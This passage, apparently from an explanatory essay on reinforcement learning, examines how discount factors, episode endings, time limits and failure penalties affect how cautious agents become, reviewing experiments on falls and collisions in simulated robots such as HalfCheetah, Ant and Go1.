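- Ant, another four-legged robot, still receives its alive bonus of 1, minus small costs for effort and contact.

These differences are small compared with the future reward lost in a fall. Cheetahs trained with the paper's own method earned about 3.9 per step, which gives a continuation value of about 390 at γ = 0.99. The extra penalty of 1 therefore increases the loss from a fall by about a quarter of a percent.

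The rule for ending an episode matters more. In the standard version of HalfCheetah, no posture ends the episode, so the task has no failure state. Daneshmand and colleagues added one by ending the episode when the agent fell. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, routinely scores above 4,800 in the standard version, but none of the six methods in their main comparison averaged that much in the modified one.

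### What the learner assumes after an ending

Many algorithms learn values by nudging the estimate for the current state towards a target after each step. The target depends on whether the task continues:

- if it continues: r + γV(s′)
- if it ends: r

The agent learns that failure ends its future rewards because the second formula omits γV(s′), the discounted estimate of those rewards. If an algorithm applies that formula to endings that don't cut off future rewards, the agent learns the wrong amount of caution.

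A time limit is the most common case. Suppose the agent runs the machine in episodes of 100 steps, cannot see how much time has passed, and treats the cut-off as a true ending. One target in 100 then omits future reward, so the average target at normal speed is r + γ(1 − 1/100)V. The agent therefore learns the same value as if the machine had a background hazard of 1% per step. At γ = 0.99, this roughly halves the machine's value and doubles the break-even risk.

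Pardo and colleagues point out that this imaginary hazard depends on the agent's behaviour. An agent that stays in one state for all T steps of an episode sees a 1/T chance of the task ending there, while an agent that always leaves the state immediately sees none. If the time limit is not part of the task, the remedy is to use r + γV(s′) at the cut-off too. A simulated hopping robot trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

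If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs a clock. Pardo and colleagues test this with a driver stuck behind a queue of cars, nine places from an exit that gives a reward of 1. Waiting moves the driver forward one place with a probability of 50%. Overtaking does so with a probability of 80% but has a 10% chance of a collision, which ends the episode. With unlimited time, moving up one place multiplies the value of the exit by

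- 0.5γ/(1 − 0.5γ) for a driver who waits
- 0.8γ/(1 − 0.1γ) for a driver who overtakes

Waiting is better when the discount factor γ is above 6/7 (about 0.857). A driver who always overtakes reaches the exit 35% of the time. With a deadline, overtaking can be better even without discounting, because a driver one place from the exit with one step left succeeds 80% of the time by overtaking and 50% by waiting. PPO learned to adjust its risk to the remaining time when its input included that time. Without that input, it learned worse strategies that varied with the random numbers used in training.

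Imitation learning has a similar weakness. In one common approach, a classifier estimates the probability D that a piece of behaviour came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward can be −ln(1−D), which is never negative, or ln D, which is never positive. If the classifier cannot tell expert and agent apart, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 or −0.69 per step. At γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth 69 or −69, while a terminal state is worth zero by default. The positive reward therefore makes the agent avoid every ending, including successful ones, and the negative reward makes it seek endings, including falls. Learning a reward for the terminal state, instead of fixing its value at zero, can remove this bias.

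In *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap Between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) show that a terminal value of zero can stop an agent from finishing a task. In their example, the agent receives a reward of −1 for moving from state 1 to state 2. From state 2, it can finish for another reward of −1 or return to state 1 for a reward of γ. Each round trip loses 1−γ in total reward, so the loss from circling forever is unlimited. But the discounted return is −1 for circling and −1−γ for finishing, so the optimal discounted policy never finishes. Setting the terminal value to 2/γ makes finishing the better choice.

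Yin and colleagues stress that an agent can prefer circling to finishing at any γ below 1, but their example changes the reward for returning along with γ. If that reward stays at 0.99 while γ rises to 0.999, circling is worth −5.5 and finishing is worth −2.0, so the agent finishes.

### Forgetting failures

An agent that learns to avoid failure stops collecting examples of it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that the agent can then forget to avoid failure. They studied deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action and are trained on a store of the agent's recent experience. Once the agent behaves well, failures disappear from that store, and the network's estimates for dangerous states can drift upwards until the agent returns to them. A larger failure penalty does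 not help, because the penalised examples disappear too.

The simplest test puts a player on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, with random noise. The reward equals the position, but a player who goes beyond either edge falls off and the episode ends. In theory, a patient agent should stay back from the edge, because at γ = 0.99 staying near 0.9 is worth about 90, while moving one step closer to the edge adds only 0.01 per step. The network learned a good policy quickly, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right. In Cart-Pole, where an agent earns 1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, the network ended up failing at a constant rate.

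Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, drawn from stores that are never emptied. The agent subtracts λF from its learning target, where λ sets the strength of this "intrinsic fear". On the hill, with λ = 40 and F covering the next five steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying past catastrophes more often, without intrinsic fear, did not improve on the standard network.

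The warning distance mattered. In Cart-Pole, a distance of five steps gave unreliable results because the fear network warned only about doomed states, when it was too late to save the pole. A distance of 20 steps worked better. This agrees with the theoretical advice to penalise the earliest doomed state, although here the warning has to come even earlier, while the agent can still escape.

The results on three Atari games were more mixed. Intrinsic fear increased the reward in all three and reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids, but agents playing Seaquest lost lives about as often as they did without it. Lipton and colleagues suggest that Seaquest may give agents a strong incentive to trade lives for points, in which case those losses were not a learning error.

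### Counting falls in simulated robots

Daneshmand and colleagues counted every fall during training and used γ = 0.99 for all methods. In their method, SafeExplorer, a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a region that the designer considers safe. The agent also learns to imitate the controller, but only from interventions that succeeded. The table compares SafeExplorer with PPO and two algorithms that try to keep falls below a limit. CPO applies the limit to each policy update, and PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty for falling. The figures are averages over ten runs of 8 million steps, or 16 million for Go1.

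| Method | HalfCheetah, falls | Ant, falls | Ant, final reward | Go1, falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 259 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 1,153 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 1,530 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 2,698 | 830 |

On Ant, PPO failed to find a policy that was safer and had a higher return, so its falls were not the result of accepting risk for a higher reward. With the recovery controller switched off after training, the SafeExplorer policy still earned 3,124 per episode and fell 90 times during the evaluation, while PPO's policy earned 299 and fell 939 times. If the SafeExplorer policy earned its reward evenly over 1,000 steps, its discounted return at γ = 0.99 would be about 310, which is more than PPO earned per episode without discounting.

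The constrained algorithms had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, which they met on HalfCheetah but not on Ant or Go1. On Go1, CPO ended with 0.96 falls per episode, 19 times its limit. It fell more often than PPO, which had no limit, and earned a tenth of PPO's reward.

The table leaves out the falls that occurred while SafeExplorer's recovery controller was being trained beforehand, which numbered 17,723 on Ant. With those falls included, SafeExplorer fell half as often as PPO on Ant, instead of 43 times less often. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that the early falls can happen in a simulator or a controlled rig, where they do little harm, and that many later training runs can reuse the same controller.

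With a different method, they also varied the penalty for each step on which the recovery controller had to act. On Go1, the average number of falls was 3,651 with a penalty of 0.3, 4,573 with a penalty of 1, and 2,314 with a penalty of 3. The largest penalty gave the fewest falls, but raising the penalty from 0.3 to 1 did not reduce them, and the numbers varied widely between runs.

Thomas and colleagues reduced failures by training an agent partly on simulated experience. The agent learns a model of how the robot moves, simulates ten steps ahead from states it has visited, and applies the failure penalty to simulated failures. They tested it on Ant and on a hopping robot, a humanoid and a cheetah whose head must not touch the ground. It earned similar or better rewards than several methods that learn only from real experience, with far fewer failures. The same algorithm without a failure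 penalty learned about as quickly but failed more often. Raising the penalty reduced failures but made rewards grow more slowly.

The comparison also included a version that restored the alive bonus in place of the penalty. A bonus of 1 per step has the same effect on the optimal policy as the paper's penalty of C = 1, but it may be too small. If rewards range from −1 to 3, for example, the paper's formula requires C above about 1.4 at γ = 0.99.

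The competing methods estimated the risk of a violation with a separate discount factor, which Thomas and colleagues tuned to 0.5 or 0.6. At 0.6, a violation certain to happen in five steps has a discounted risk of only about 0.08. On the hopping robot, those methods treated an action as too risky only if its discounted risk exceeded 0.3. They therefore reacted only to danger a few steps away, while Thomas and colleagues' agent looked ten steps ahead. This shorter view may explain part of the difference in violations, but the experiment does not separate its effect from the benefit of the learned model.

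Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested their automatically adjusted penalty on a robot that moves towards a goal among obstacles. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1. A standard algorithm and two algorithms with a limit of zero collisions all earned high returns but collided often, usually early in the episode, so the latter two clearly broke their limit. With the adjusted penalty, the standard algorithm collided far less often but earned somewhat lower returns. Its original risk of collision may therefore have been worth taking under the original rewards, unlike PPO's risk of falling on Ant.

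In a smaller experiment, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid next to a patch of lava, with a quarter of its moves going in a random direction. They set the reward for entering the lava to values between −5 and 0. Weak penalties led to unsafe policies, while strong ones lengthened the training. The adjusted penalty balanced safety and training time well, and it grew when the moves became more random.

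### Caution takes time to learn

Many learning algorithms start with value estimates close to zero. At first, the estimates therefore imply that failure would lose the agent almost no future reward, even if γ is high, and the agent has no reason to avoid failure until it learns the value of survival.

In the machine example, an agent can take many updates to become cautious. Suppose it knows the risk and all the rewards but starts with an estimate of V = 0 and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation. Early in training, even a very patient agent behaves as if it were close to a deadline. With r = 1, g = 1, p = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, it prefers high speed until V exceeds 20.2, which takes 15 updates. With p = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, V has to exceed about 500, which takes about 460 updates. A real learner needs many more because it moves only part of the way towards each target.

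The agent also has to learn the risk. At the break-even risk of one in 2,000 (γ = 0.999, g = 0.5), it needs about 6,000 fast steps to have a 95% chance of seeing a breakdown. To estimate the risk to within about 50% of its true value, it needs around 16 breakdowns, or 32,000 fast steps. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to the effective horizon, because a more patient agent has to detect smaller risks.

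The agent does not need a precise estimate of every risk. In the original example at γ = 0.99, the break-even risk is about 1% and the true risk is 5%, so a rough estimate is enough to choose normal speed. Precision matters only for risks near the break-even point, and there the wrong choice lowers expected return only slightly.

### When failure ends the learning

In these experiments, a fall ended only the current episode. The simulator reset the robot after each of PPO's 37,600 falls on Ant, and training continued. The value estimates, however, included no reward after a fall.

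Without such resets, standard guarantees for learning no longer apply. Q-learning, for example, is certain to find the optimal policy for a small MDP only if it keeps trying every action in every state, which an agent can't do after it takes a fatal action.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and finds two unmarked buttons. One permanently raises its reward to 3 per step, and the other destroys the agent. The agent can only find out which is which by pressing one. If it never does, it gives up two-thirds of the reward it could have earned, but pressing one carries a 50% chance of losing all future reward. No learning method can therefore guarantee a near-optimal result, however long the agent lives.

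Pressing a button is the same kind of gamble as rebuilding the machine, because what the agent learns remains useful. If pressing it reduces reward by 4, an agent that considers both arrangements equally likely should press it only if γ is above 0.889. A more patient agent can therefore be more willing to risk permanent failure by exploring.

Outside knowledge can solve the problem. If a supervisor knows which button is fatal and can veto it, the agent can safely collect 3 per step. The recovery controller in SafeExplorer provides such knowledge, and so does a simulator in which the agent can fail first. A learned model helps only if the agent can predict the failure from earlier experience. Thomas and colleagues' agent, for example, starts by acting at random in the simulator, where falls do no damage.

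### Experiments that change the discount factor

None of the experiments on falls and collisions described here varies γ alone and counts failures. Daneshmand et al. and Thomas et al. both use γ = 0.99 for rewards throughout. The theory behind Nangue Tasse et al.'s penalty has no discounting. Chen's Q-learning agent reproduced the safe zone near failure, but only at γ = 0.95. Knox and Stone varied γ, but in tasks that ended in success.

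Pardo and colleagues come closest to testing this. They compared γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 on simulated robots. With a clock, PPO learned well at both values. Without one, it often did well at first under γ = 0.99 and then stopped improving, because better agents reached the time limit more often and received contradictory targets. Under γ = 1 the contradictions were larger, and learning often broke down. In one case, the agent learned to stand still and collect its alive bonus. This looks like the extreme caution that the theory predicts for a very patient agent, but γ = 1 also made learning unstable, and the experiment can't show whether patience or instability caused the behaviour. It also measured reward rather than falls.

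Instability is one reason designers keep γ below 1 even when they care about total reward. Yin and colleagues note that this is common practice, and it means that agents are often tested on a different objective from the one they were trained on. At γ = 0.99 and g = 0.5, the optimal agent accepts a 0.5% risk of failure per step. Over a 1,000-step test, this gives a 99% chance of failure, so an agent could learn perfectly and still fail in almost every test episode.

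Lipton and colleagues give another reason for a lower γ. Their analysis lets the agent plan with a discount factor γ_plan that is below the true γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a fear network trained on N examples, the loss in average reward is at most of the order of

λ · (1−γ)/(1−γ_plan) · (complexity of the fear network)/N + (γ−γ_plan)/(1−γ_plan)

The first term of the bound comes from errors in the fear network, which matter less to a short-sighted agent. The second is the loss from being short-sighted. With γ = 0.99, planning at γ_plan = 0.98 halves the first term but adds 0.5, and planning at 0.9 divides the first term by ten but adds 0.9. The largest possible average reward is 1, so the bound is very weak in either case. Lipton and colleagues state that the loss vanishes as N grows, but their formula gives this only if γ_plan equals γ.

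The bound also covers only the loss of reward, including the fear penalties, and not the number of catastrophes. Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 reduces the future reward the agent stands to lose in a catastrophe by about nine-tenths, so the fear penalty has to provide most of the caution.
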